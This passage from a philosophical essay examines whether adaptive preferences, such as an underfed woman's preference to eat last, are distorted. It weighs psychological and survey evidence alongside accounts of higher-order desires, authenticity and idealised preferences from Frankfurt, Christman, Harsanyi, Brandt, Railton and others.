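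A related kind of experiment has also raised doubts about Festinger's theory. People write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their opinion more. Vaidis (2024) reported a replication in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, in which feeling free made no significant difference. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, cautions that the replication tested one popular procedure and was not meant to refute the whole theory. Whether or not they had felt free, people who wrote against their own opinion moved towards what they had written, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. This gives modest support to Kuran's worry that people who keep up a pretence may come to believe it, though the laboratories measured opinions minutes after a single essay rather than after years of pretence.

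### Grapes that people failed to reach

The fox jumped for the grapes and missed, rather than trading them for something else. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied something closer to his situation in six experiments with 1,304 people, summarised in Pedersen (2020), *Greener grass or sour grapes?* They randomly gave people good or bad feedback, which in five of the experiments was about a practice round of a cognitive test. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, the feedback was false, with half the people told they had come in the bottom fifth and half told they had come in the top fifth. Participants then predicted how happy, grateful and proud they would feel if they came in the top tenth on the real test.

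People who had received bad feedback predicted that they would feel all three feelings less strongly. They also claimed that this kind of performance had nothing to do with who they were or with their future success. When they later heard they had earned a top score, they were as happy as everyone else and much happier than they had predicted.

Because the feedback was random, differences in ability or ambition can't explain the result. But the researchers measured expected happiness, not preference. Someone may expect little joy from a high score and still much prefer it to a low one. Their finding is closer to the false belief of La Fontaine's fox. Elster would treat people's change of heart when they succeeded as a sign that they had adapted, whereas Baber would say they had wanted to do well all along. To decide between them, we would need to know what people would have given up for a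 high score just after hearing the bad news.

Failure can make future success look either more or less attractive. In *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave 350 people a "fun quiz" on estimating weights, such as a whale's, and quantities, such as the number of leaves in a picture. People told they had done well at one kind of estimate and badly at the other expected more happiness from a future high score on the kind they had done badly at. In a second experiment, with 407 people, failure made success look less attractive when the test threatened people's opinion of their own intelligence. When the test posed little threat, there was only partial support for failure making success look more attractive.

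If this is right, people devalue what they can't get partly to protect their opinion of themselves, and unavailability alone is not enough to make them do it. The underfed woman has not failed at anything when her family gives her a smaller share of food. She would have more reason to stop wanting an equal share if she took the smaller one as a judgment on her worth.

Perhaps the closest laboratory parallel to an adaptive preference comes from Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. Before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 people different accounts of how likely George W. Bush or Al Gore was to win, and asked how desirable each presidency would be. Supporters of either party rated a candidate as more desirable when his victory seemed more likely, even if they opposed him, but people without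 a party did not. A candidate's chance of winning is no reason to like him, so the partisans were adjusting their preferences to what they expected to get.

However, most of these experiments found only small changes in ratings, which reverse a preference only when the two options were nearly tied to begin with. A Democrat who warms slightly to Bush almost certainly still prefers Gore. The underfed woman, if her preference is adaptive, has come to prefer too little food to enough. No experimenter could ethically try to produce a change that large, so it would be unfair to expect laboratory evidence of it. But we also can't assume that the process that slightly changes how people rate a toaster and a radio could, given enough time, produce a preference like hers.

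### Widows, patients and television

Sen's best-known evidence about serious deprivation comes from a 1944 health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. He reports in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Leaving aside those who said they were ill, 45.6 per cent of the widowers described their health as indifferent, and none of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, so they were very unlikely to be that much healthier than the men.

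The figures record only how the widows described their health. The widows may have judged it by a lower standard, thought it wrong to complain, or seen no point in complaining to a surveyor. Any of these would be a reason to distrust surveys of self-reported health, which was Sen's main point. He later noted a similar mismatch between two Indian states. People in Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar but report more illness, presumably because they have more schooling and see more doctors. This evidence doesn't show what the widows wanted. A woman who calls her health good because she has always felt tired might still gladly accept treatment.

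Studies of patients come closer to separating happiness from preference. After a colostomy, a patient's waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed patients for six months after they left hospital, some with permanent colostomies and others with colostomies that surgeons expected to reverse. Those with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives, but those waiting for a reversal did not, although their prospects were objectively better.

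This is good evidence that people adjust more easily to what they can't change. It isn't conclusive, because patients weren't randomly assigned to permanent or temporary colostomies, and the illnesses that lead to each differ. It is also evidence about satisfaction rather than preferences. A patient who has stopped waiting for a cure may be happier for that reason alone, and still accept a cure if a surgeon offers one.

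In an earlier paper, *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith and other colleagues measured preferences more directly by asking people how much of their remaining life they would give up to live without a colostomy. Current patients would give up less than former patients, whose answers resembled those of people who had never had one. Patients' preferences may have adapted to the colostomy and changed back after it was reversed. This would fit Elster's reversal test, since former patients know what a colostomy is like. But former patients may also remember the experience as worse than it was, as the paper's title suggests, or they may have disliked their colostomies more in the first place. Current patients would still give up some of their remaining life to be rid of the colostomy, so adaptation seems to have weakened their preference for a healthy bowel without reversing it.

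Evidence about poverty in richer countries is similarly indirect. According to LibreTexts, Tania Burchardt analysed the 1970 British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in a single week, and found that young people's aspirations depended on their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, those who had experienced deprivation and inequality were systematically less likely to stay. They may have stopped wanting more education because people like them rarely got it. But they may also have needed wages sooner, or had good reason to expect less from a longer education, in which case they were choosing sensibly among poor options. David Clark, who reviewed the evidence from development studies in 2009, thought it gave only limited support to claims about adaptation and was often hard to interpret.

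If preferences have adapted to a narrow set of options, they should change when people see that others live differently. In *The Power of TV*, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) surveyed women in rural India from 2001 to 2003, while cable television was reaching some of their villages. Many popular programmes showed urban women who had jobs and more freedom at home. Compared with women in villages whose access had not changed, women in villages that got cable became less likely to say that it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a son. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children.

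This is better evidence than a single survey, because Jensen and Oster compared changes within the same villages over time. But they could not assign cable at random, and a village that was about to get it might have been changing for other reasons, although they found no sign of this in earlier trends. Women may also have learned from television which answers educated visitors like to hear. The fall in births is harder to explain that way, but births depend on husbands and contraception as well as on what women want. If the women's attitudes did change, they might have learned that other arrangements were possible, or adopted the values of the people on the screen. Their earlier attitudes were adaptive only if they had formed because nothing better seemed available, and we can't determine that from Jensen and Oster's survey.

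### Do the disadvantaged defend the system?

Evidence about false consciousness would have to concern beliefs, and the most ambitious attempt to supply it is system justification theory. The psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji, who introduced the theory in 1994, argued that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate, sometimes at the expense of their own and their group's interests. Kay and colleagues drew partly on this theory to interpret their election study.

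The theory claims that those who lose most from a system may sometimes defend it most. In *Social Inequality and the Reduction of Ideological Dissonance on Behalf of the System*, Jost, Pelham and colleagues (2003) reasoned that disadvantaged people have a greater need to justify the system because they support and take part in arrangements that harm them. In American surveys, they found that people with low incomes were more likely than those with high incomes to agree that large pay differences are necessary to make people work hard. Poorer Latinos were also more likely than better-off Latinos to trust government officials.

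Mark Brandt (2013), in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?*, tested the claim on a much larger scale. He combined two long-running American surveys with the World Values Survey, for a total of 151,794 respondents, and compared people of higher and lower status in their trust in government and confidence in social institutions. On average, status made almost no difference, or people of higher status had more trust and confidence. The pattern that Jost and his colleagues had reported also did not appear reliably in societies with greater inequality or more civil liberties, where they would most expect it.

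Jost later replied that his theory never implied that disadvantaged people usually defend the system more than advantaged people do, only that they can in some conditions, and that the motive to defend the system exists at every level of society. This is a fair account of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any pattern in Brandt's data would fit it. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears have argued that no special motive to defend the system is needed. Poor people may support a system because they identify with their country or hope their group will eventually do better within it. Jost and his colleagues answered that these explanations don't cover people who defend arrangements that offer them little hope.

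The comparison between rich and poor may not be the most important one. If 60 per cent of rich people and 40 per cent of poor people thought an unjust system fair, Brandt would count this against the claim that the disadvantaged defend it most. Yet those 40 per cent of poor people would still be wrong about something that hurts them. But a survey showing that most poor people trust the government would not establish false consciousness, because they might be right to trust it. Researchers have to examine the society as well as its people to show that a belief is false or unsupported. For example, the claim that incomes must differ for people to work hard is at least partly true, and survey researchers rarely ask respondents how large a difference they have in mind.

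### Dissent out of earshot

The political scientist James Scott had a more basic objection to inferring consent from what subordinate people say and do. For his book *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived for more than a year in a Malaysian rice-growing village, where combine harvesters had recently taken away much of the paid work that poor families depended on. The poor were usually polite to the landowners who hired the machines. Among themselves, they called these landowners stingy and accused them of neglecting their obligations, and some stole small amounts of grain or worked as slowly as they dared. A visitor who saw only their behavior in front of the rich might have thought they accepted their position.

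In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott distinguished the public transcript, which is what subordinates say in front of the powerful, from the hidden transcript, which is what they say among themselves. He also separated a "thick" version of false consciousness, in which people believe the arrangement is just, from a "thin" one, in which they believe only that it is inevitable. He rejected the thick version as a general account of subordinate groups. He doubted even the thin one, because people who had never seen another social order still told stories and held festivals in which the ranks were reversed. Jayamma fits the thin version best, but if she was right that her wages would never change, her belief wasn't false consciousness.

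Scott's evidence shows that public consent is a poor guide to private opinion, but it doesn't show that everyone dissents in private. His villagers could complain about the rich to neighbours in the same position, and so learn that others were angry too. A young wife who lives with her husband's family may have nobody to complain to. She may hide her dissent even more carefully than the villagers did, or she may never have heard anyone express dissent. Scott could tell whether the villagers were hiding dissent because he stayed long enough for them to talk freely in front of him. A surveyor who visits once with a questionnaire will hear mostly what people are willing to tell a stranger, and that may be all that anyone heard from the widows of Singur.

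## Can a person's own deeper preferences show that one of her preferences is distorted?

A person can disagree with herself about what to prefer, and some philosophers think this allows us to criticise her preferences without relying on anyone's judgement but hers. Suppose the underfed woman prefers going short of food to eating properly but wishes she didn't. Someone who questions her preference is then only agreeing with a wish she already has. No available standard is less intrusive, but to use it we need to know which of her preferences are deeper and why those should overrule the others.

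### Wanting not to want

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known answer in a 1971 paper about free will. He imagined a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and the craving may well be stronger. But he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. When the craving moves him instead, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own made him take the drug.

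Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a desire to be moved by a particular desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to move her. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel their craving so that he understands them better, but have no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with a "wanton", who acts on whatever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one it is. He also describes a willing addict, who is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

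We can say the same about preferences. A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. Suppose the underfed woman's family moves to a city, where she trains as a nurse and her husband begs her to eat more. At every meal she would still rather he had the food. But she wishes she could get rid of this preference, and she tells her daughters not to copy her. On Frankfurt's account the preference is alien to her because she doesn't want it to move her. Her husband therefore isn't imposing his values on her when he fills her plate.

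Gerald Dworkin was more interested in what people can do about their wants. In the 1988 definition that Colburn quotes, autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. This extends the test to people who have never reflected on their preferences, because a preference would be suspect if its owner would repudiate it on reflection. Colburn considers whether Elster could use this idea to explain why adaptive preferences are worse than character planning, in which a person's higher-order preferences shape her first-order ones.

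However, some alien preferences, such as the addict's craving, are not adaptive, and some adaptive preferences are not alien. The teenager who comes to prefer philosophy to composing may be delighted that she does. Enoch points out that even the fox, while he still craves the grapes, may want to stop craving them. If so, adapting satisfies this higher-level desire and leaves him more at peace with himself. Relief from inner conflict is presumably one reason people adapt. Anyone who looks for inner conflict will therefore mostly find incomplete adaptations.

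### Clashes with what matters most to her

A person's deeper preferences can be her deep commitments rather than preferences about her other preferences. Enoch describes deep commitments as ones that stay fairly stable over time, give structure to a person's life and express what she finds valuable. A preference that fits these commitments is more fully her own than one that clashes with them. He calls this kind of autonomy nonalienation and distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is having the final say. The underfed woman may have the final say about what she eats even if her preference doesn't fit her deepest commitments.

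This coherence test is closer to how people criticise themselves. A mother who has built her life around her children may notice that hunger is making her too weak to look after them. She can see that something has to change even if she has no theory about which desires should move her.

But the clash alone doesn't show which preference she should give up. If she grew up believing that good wives eat last, being a good wife is probably among her most stable commitments, and her occasional wish for a second helping is the preference that doesn't fit. Enoch mentions a woman deeply committed to sexual modesty who finds herself wanting to sleep with the man she is having a drink with. He tentatively suggests that if they do sleep together, this may violate her autonomy as nonalienation. But if she is committed to modesty because her society punishes immodest women, the coherence test would count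 her desire as suspect and not her commitment. An oppressive upbringing starts early and affects most of a person's life, so it is particularly likely to produce stable commitments that structure her life.

Not every clash between a person's preferences needs a remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, many feminists reject the idea that a person's sense of identity has to be coherent, because sex, race and class may each pull her in a different direction. *Life as an Adjunct* looks for an account on which someone can be autonomous despite having absorbed conflicting values. A woman devoted both to her research and to being at home with her children has a painful problem, but neither preference is necessarily distorted.

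Anita Superson's *Feminist Ethics* (2024) offers more help in choosing between the sides. Superson says that a person forms what she calls deformed desires under unjust conditions, that satisfying them benefits the unjust system, often at the person's own expense, and that they lead her to believe wrongly that she is the one who benefits. Many feminists, Superson reports, think that women also have nondeformed desires, some of them for their own welfare. In an example she takes from Lois Pineau, a woman who wants men to dominate her in sex may, deep down, want sex in which each partner respects what the other wants. Superson describes a view on which this woman is autonomous when she acts on the wish for respect, because that best promotes her welfare.

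If this is right, deformed desires usually conflict with a desire for one's own good, and most people who have them have their own reason to resist them. That seems plausible. The underfed woman would rather her husband had more than enough, but she presumably doesn't want to be tired and ill.

A conflict between two desires still doesn't show which one is deformed. A father who sits up all night with a sick child acts against his desire for sleep, and nobody thinks he should mistrust his love for the child. Superson identifies deformed desires by where they come from and whom they benefit, and a person could check both without looking for a conflict. Uma Narayan wrote about the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They find the veil uncomfortable and recognise that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they also value the propriety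 and standing it gives them. Superson classes a woman's wish not to trip over her veil as nondeformed, and her wish not to appear sexually available as deformed. Narayan thinks the women are making real choices of their own within severe limits. A woman with both wishes couldn't tell which wish, if either, is deformed by noticing that they conflict, because each conflicts with the other equally.

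Some people also have very little desire for their own good. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a "Deferential Wife" who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to another city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she thinks they matter less than his. In an earlier paper, *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), Superson argues that desires like hers are irrational for an agent who appreciates her equal worth. Even if that is right, the Deferential Wife doesn't appreciate her equal worth, so anyone who criticises her on this ground is no longer appealing to preferences she already has.

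### Why should the higher level win?

In 1986 Marilyn Friedman described a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's account, she would be more autonomous if she overcame her reluctance. But Colburn observes that our intuitions tend to favour the reluctance, which seems to be the one part of her that her upbringing did not shape.

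Perhaps we favour the wife's reluctance to wash the dishes over her wish to be more willing only because we disapprove of wifely obedience. A husband might be just as reluctant and wish he weren't so lazy, because his parents taught him to do his share. Like hers, his higher-order wish comes from his upbringing and conflicts with what he feels like doing. Yet most of us would side with his higher-order wish and against hers. The difference must lie in what they want or how they were brought up, and neither can be determined from the structure of their preferences alone.

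Gary Watson had already raised the general problem in 1975: a desire about another desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should have any special authority. If the wife's wish to be obedient is her own only because she also wants to have that wish, we have to ask whether this further desire is her own, and so on without end. If her wish to be obedient can be her own without further endorsement, then her reluctance to wash the dishes can be too.

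Frankfurt replied that a person can identify with a desire wholeheartedly, and that once she does, she need not go further. He compared her to someone checking a sum, who may reasonably stop when she keeps getting the same answer and has no doubt about it. That is a good reply to the charge that stopping is arbitrary, but repeated checking doesn't help someone who has learned the wrong multiplication table. She will get the same wrong answer every time and grow more confident of it. The underfed woman is in much the same position if she checks her preference against values she learned from the people who taught her to eat last.

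Watson proposed that an action is a person's own when it flows from her values rather than just her wants. This avoids the regress, and it explains why the unwilling addict's craving isn't fully his own, since he sees no value in taking the drug. But people can absorb values as easily as wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this objection to a college student described by Paul Benson. She does well in her studies and has many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and spends a lot of time and money on her hair, skin and figure. If she has come to value looking right, her beauty treatments flow from her values, and Watson's account would count them as her own.

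Natalie Stoljar made a similar point using the sociologist Kristin Luker's research on women who took risks with contraception. Some of these women accepted the norms that women shouldn't plan for sex and that real women get pregnant and have children. As Superson recounts, Stoljar argues that such a woman might pass several tests. She may weigh the costs and benefits, have consistent beliefs and desires, and not be deceiving herself about how she came by her desires. She may also endorse her desire to take the risk, because of what she believes about motherhood. If so, she passes the endorsement test because of the same norm that led Stoljar to doubt whether her choice was her own.

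### Deep oppression

Enoch calls a person's oppression deep when she endorses, at every level, a preference that the oppression caused. The underfed woman in his example does this. He considers her less autonomous than a woman who struggles against such a preference, even though the underfed woman has no inner conflict.

We can imagine her at three ages. At eighteen she wants an equal share of the food and sees nothing wrong with wanting it, although she can't get it. At twenty-five she still wants it but is ashamed of herself. At forty she prefers to go short and is proud of it. If we looked only for inner conflict, we would find it only at twenty-five, and Frankfurt's hierarchy would lead us to blame her wish for food. The conflict is gone by forty, which would look like an improvement but is a sign that the custom has affected her more deeply. We know this only because we know about the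 earlier years, since a woman who has always had enough to eat, and is glad of it, is just as free of conflict.

Philosophers raise a similar objection by imagining a hypnotist who implants a desire along with every higher-order attitude needed to support it. The victim would satisfy Frankfurt's conditions immediately.

John Christman replies by asking how the person would react to the history of her desire. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is authentically hers if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. By 2009 he was asking whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on how it arose, meaning that she would judge it negatively or have a negative emotional reaction to it. This test handles the hypnotist case well, because most victims would be horrified to learn where their desire came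 from. It may also help some oppressed people. If the underfed woman learned that her mother-in-law had invented the custom to save money, her feelings about it might change permanently.

But the underfed woman might learn the whole history of her preference, including who benefited from it, and feel grateful to the mother who taught her to put her family first. Benson raised a similar objection to Christman's earlier test. His student had absorbed the norms of beauty so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched them take hold. The woman's reaction to her upbringing depends on attitudes it gave her, which is why Enoch thinks Christman has to call her fully autonomous once she is sufficiently oppressed. The test may also wrongly count a preference as distorted. A pianist who learns that her parents only wanted to outdo the neighbours may feel sick of playing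 for a month, but that hardly shows that her love of the piano was distorted.

According to Andrea Westlund, autonomous people are prepared to answer critics of their commitments, including imaginary ones, with reasons (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Moral Psychology*, 2009). Hill's Deferential Wife fails this test because she has no real answer when someone asks why her husband's preferences should count for more than hers. An equally deferential woman who appeals to the Bible and takes objections seriously passes. Westlund has found a real difference between these women, since the first is in the grip of her commitment in a way that the second isn't. But the underfed woman may also be able to explain why a wife should put her husband first and respond to objections, in which case she passes too.

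Some philosophers accept this result. Friedman, despite her earlier case about the dishes, argued in 2003 that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religion can be autonomous if she has reflected on her situation and her religion is what she really cares about. She added that coercion makes such reflection less reliable, and that the woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. According to Enoch, Christman comes close to accepting that the deeply oppressed can be autonomous, and Suzy Killmister accepts a similar conclusion about her own theory. Enoch also considers a bleaker defence of Frankfurt. If no part of the underfed woman objects to her hunger, then there is no self for it to be alien to, and her oppression is complete. He would accept this defence only if he had no alternative, but he thinks he can instead ask whether injustice shaped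 her preference.

Calling her autonomous is less outrageous than it may sound, because her husband may still wrong her by taking food that she needs and he doesn't, whether or not she minds. Friedman and others also want to avoid a theory that entitles strangers to tell a woman that her considered choices aren't really hers. Serene Khader, who doesn't think adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy, objects that it is false and condescending to treat people who have them as unable to make their own decisions. But a preference-satisfaction theorist who calls the woman autonomous then has no reason to discount her preference.

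A person whose preferences seem to be in harmony may never have had occasion to say otherwise. Diana Meyers describes educational programmes on female genital cutting that invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, or to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Such questions may bring out a reluctance that a woman had hardly admitted to herself. If she decides that she wants to act on the reluctance, as the nurse in the city would, she has identified a distorted preference by her own standards. If she is ashamed of it, like Friedman's wife, her higher-order preferences will support the distorted preference, and we can't correct them without appealing to something else. If she feels no reluctance, she can answer every question honestly and still go on eating last.

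## Would full information and good reasoning remove the distortion?

The underfed woman might answer differently if she knew more. Perhaps she believes that men need twice as much food as women, or can't remember ever being properly fed. Many philosophers and economists therefore look to her idealised preferences: what she would prefer, or would want her actual self to prefer, if she were fully informed and reasoned well. These are supposed to be her own preferences, not her critics', although she may never have them.

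### "True" preferences

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, defends the view that the only ultimate test of what is good for someone is what that person wants. This seems to imply that nobody can want what is bad for them, but Harsanyi accepts that people do. He thinks this can only mean that what they seek conflicts with their own preferences at some deeper level. He therefore distinguishes a person's true preferences from her manifest ones, which show in her behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

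Harsanyi holds that the best arrangement is the one with the highest average utility, where utilities represent people's preferences and their strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the custom gives the husband 9 and his wife 6, while equal shares would give him 8 and her 5, because she would be ashamed of eating so much. The custom has the higher average, 7.5 to 6.5. But if her true preferences would give her 3 under the custom and 8 under equal shares, equal shares have the higher average, 8 to 6. To use the second calculation, an official would have to know her true preferences, and Harsanyi admits that we often lack reliable information about them.

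Harsanyi also excludes true preferences that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. This exclusion does little for the underfed woman, since her husband's liking for a third helping isn't malicious, and it could even be used against her. If she came to think that he had taken advantage of her for years, she might want an equal share and also want him to go hungry for a month. Harsanyi would ignore only the second wish, but an official who heard both in one angry speech might dismiss them together.

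Robert Goodin looked for grounds within a person's own preferences on which a utilitarian could discount one of them. In *Laundering preferences* (1986), he compares two ways of stopping nasty preferences from determining policy. A constitution can give people rights that rule out certain results whatever the majority wants, or we can refuse to count certain preferences. Goodin favours refusing to count them, partly because a state that counts someone's wish to humiliate his neighbours has already shown them disrespect, even if he is outvoted.

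Some of Goodin's grounds are familiar, such as that choices may misrepresent what people prefer and that people may have higher-order preferences against the preferences they act on. He adds that people may have implicit preferences, which they are committed to without acknowledging them. He borrows an example from Gerald Dworkin, in which a driver fully understands the risk of an accident but won't wear a seat belt. Whatever the driver wants from life, he will probably need his health to get it, so we can overrule his refusal by appealing to his implicit preference for health. The underfed woman also needs her strength for nearly everything she wants to do for her family. But she would have to give up something she is proud of, while the driver would give up only a little comfort. Goodin lets the more central preference win, and being a good wife may be as central to her plans as being healthy.

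Goodin also discusses the more drastic proposal of ignoring what Ronald Dworkin calls external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. This would exclude the woman's preference that her husband have more than enough, but it would also exclude her preference that her children have enough. The proposal would remove unselfish preferences whether or not oppression contributed to them.

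### Brandt's repeated exposure

Harsanyi doesn't explain how information would change what someone wants. Richard Brandt tried to in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), using the psychology of learning. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", or, in a phrase that Loeb (1995) quotes, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings the available, relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when it bears on the desire. Brandt counts information as available if scientists of the day accept it or public evidence supports it, and as relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants (Velleman, 1988). Nobody may use praise, threats or their own prestige to influence her. Brandt thought that people acquire many desires by association, and that such desires weaken when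 people keep noticing that the association doesn't hold. He expected the procedure to remove desires that depend on false beliefs, were produced artificially by parents or culture, generalise from untypical cases, or were exaggerated by early deprivation.

Suppose the underfed woman tries it. Each evening, as she serves the rice, she pictures what the shortage is doing to her body and how little the third helping does for her husband. She reminds herself that in other families husbands and wives eat equally well and nobody suffers. If she goes short because she thinks men need the extra food, she may change her mind in a week. It may take longer if she goes short because her mother scolded her whenever she reached for more, and a second helping still feels shameful, even if her mother died years ago. Brandt would expect the shame to fade if she kept picturing herself eating while nothing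 bad happened.

But the facts also include her husband's pleasure in his food and her own pride in providing it. Bringing these to mind every evening might strengthen her preference. Or her upbringing might have ingrained the preference so deeply that picturing the facts would never change it. Brandt would then have to call the preference rational, and it would escape criticism because her upbringing had been so thorough.

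Brandt's procedure also threatens preferences that seem healthy. He saw that people could conceivably lose almost any learned liking, including affection for their mothers or a fondness for Christmas carols, by dwelling long enough on how they acquired it. To avoid calling all of these irrational, he counted only desires that the exercise would actually weaken. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that this is no distinction, because what would happen in a treatment that nobody undergoes is as hypothetical as what conceivably might. That seems too strong, since we can say that a glass would break if someone dropped it, even though it conceivably might bounce. But Piper's objection does draw attention to a practical problem, since we can test the glass much more easily than we can test whether a woman's affection for her husband would survive Brandt's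 procedure.

The result may also depend on how a person pictures the facts. Velleman argues that the same facts can be represented in ways that affect people's desires differently, and that Brandt gives us no way to choose among them. The underfed woman could accurately picture her shortage as a column of figures, as a swollen ankle, or as food she went without so that her son could grow strong. Allan Gibbard added that vividness sometimes misleads. In his example, someone who pictured in detail what goes on inside people as they eat might lose the desire to eat in company, but we wouldn't say that he had corrected a mistake.

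### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton imagines a version of a person who is fully and vividly informed and makes no errors of reasoning about means and ends. He asks what this adviser would want the actual person to want or pursue, not whether the actual person's desires would survive exposure to the facts. The adviser has to choose for someone less well informed, because a fully informed woman has no use for a doctor. If we simply copied her preferences, we would conclude that the underfed woman has no use for one either.

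Railton's example in *Moral Realism* (1986) is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so an informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Lonnie doesn't know he has any reason to want them, but they are plausibly good for him, and he would presumably agree once he felt better.

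The underfed woman's adviser would know exactly how much iron the woman lacks, how her husband would feel if he ate less, and what it is like to wake up rested and well fed. The adviser might recommend a larger share because she has come to care about the woman's health for its own sake, or because she cares about the husband as much as ever and has worked out that a healthy wife can look after him for longer. In the second case, she would stop recommending more food as soon as the woman's health made no difference to him. If the woman could live on slightly too little for years and still do all her work, the adviser might tell her to carry on.

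The adviser might even recommend an adaptive preference. Suppose the woman's in-laws would punish her for asking for more, and wanting more would only make her miserable. Someone who cared about her might reasonably hope she stops wanting it. This is a problem if we define what is good for her as whatever the adviser would want her to want. We can avoid it by asking instead what the adviser would like her to have. The adviser could then say that an equal share would be better for her, even though she can't get one at present and will suffer less if she doesn't think about it.

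It is less clear whether the adviser would want her to have an equal share if it were freely available. Railton's procedure adds information and removes mistakes, but it starts from the woman's own motives. If she knew everything and still preferred that her husband have more than enough, her adviser would have no ground for recommending otherwise. In a case of deep oppression, the adviser may be better informed than she is but hold the same oppressive values.

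### Knowing about a better life without wanting it

Susan Babbitt argued in *Feminism and Objective Interests* (1993) that full information may not remove the distortion, because oppression may have denied a person the interest in her own flourishing that would make the information matter to her. Hill's Deferential Wife could learn that she has talents and that other women use theirs, and still see no reason to develop hers. Babbitt did see the appeal of defining a person's good by her informed choices, since this respects her without implying that whatever she chooses is good for her.

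Suppose a nurse tells the underfed woman how much a woman of her size needs to eat. The woman understands and believes the figures, but she doesn't think they settle who should have the rice. Telling her about women who eat equally with their husbands may not help either, because she may think the way those women live has nothing to do with her. On Babbitt's view, she lacks a sense of herself as someone whose flourishing matters, and she may need to live differently before she can acquire one.

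A defender of full information can reply that Babbitt has supplied too little of it. Vivid knowledge of another life includes knowing what it is like to take your own needs seriously, which you can't learn from a leaflet. Baber would add that a woman who has only ever known one code of conduct might drop it once she understood another. This is a good reply for many women, and Babbitt hasn't shown that information would fail in every case. Whether it would fail depends on the woman's psychology.

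But if information can include the experience of thinking that you matter, it is hard to say whether the woman has learned something or become someone else. In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, Superson accepts that full information doesn't exclude slavish desires, so she also requires a person to appreciate her equal worth. The Deferential Wife doesn't share that moral judgement, and the underfed woman may not either. Idealisation was attractive because it seemed not to need a moral judgement.

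### Can one person know all her possible lives?

Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. To compare the lives open to the underfed woman, the adviser has to know what each would be like. That requires something closer to first-hand experience than reading descriptions, because someone who has had little schooling may not understand from a description what study could mean to her.

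In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considered two ways to give an adviser first-hand knowledge of different lives. In the first, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. In Sobel's example, an Amish person would experience Amish life differently if she remembered living in many other ways. If the underfed woman's adviser has already spent twenty years as a nurse in the city, she can't find out what it is like to serve the rice without ever having imagined doing anything else. The order of the lives would also matter, since village life would be different after city life.

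The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. She would then remember being devout and being sceptical, and remember both wanting to obey and thinking obedience contemptible. Sobel saw no reason to assume that recovering these memories all at once would let her compare the lives well. He also suggested that a fully informed person might feel about her actual, limited life as we would feel about living with severe brain damage, and might even want it to end, though that would be a strange reason for thinking that the woman would be better off dead.

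Rosati (1995) argued that the difficulty comes from character as well as memory. People can appreciate some lives only if they have certain traits. An impatient person can't fully appreciate what a patient one gets from a quiet afternoon, and nobody can be both at once. Whoever compares the lives must have some character, which will make her better at appreciating some of them than others. An adviser with the underfed woman's character may miss what is good about independence, but giving her the nurse's character largely decides the comparison in advance.

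Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. She claims that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, as Norlin (1995) summarises in his review of her paper. Information might change the adviser so much that the woman has no more reason to listen to her than to a well-meaning stranger. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also thinks the theory can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because it identifies a person with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives, so her adviser would take them into account. This makes it easier to see why the woman should listen. But if her ideal is to be a wife who eats last, it also makes the adviser less likely to tell her anything new.

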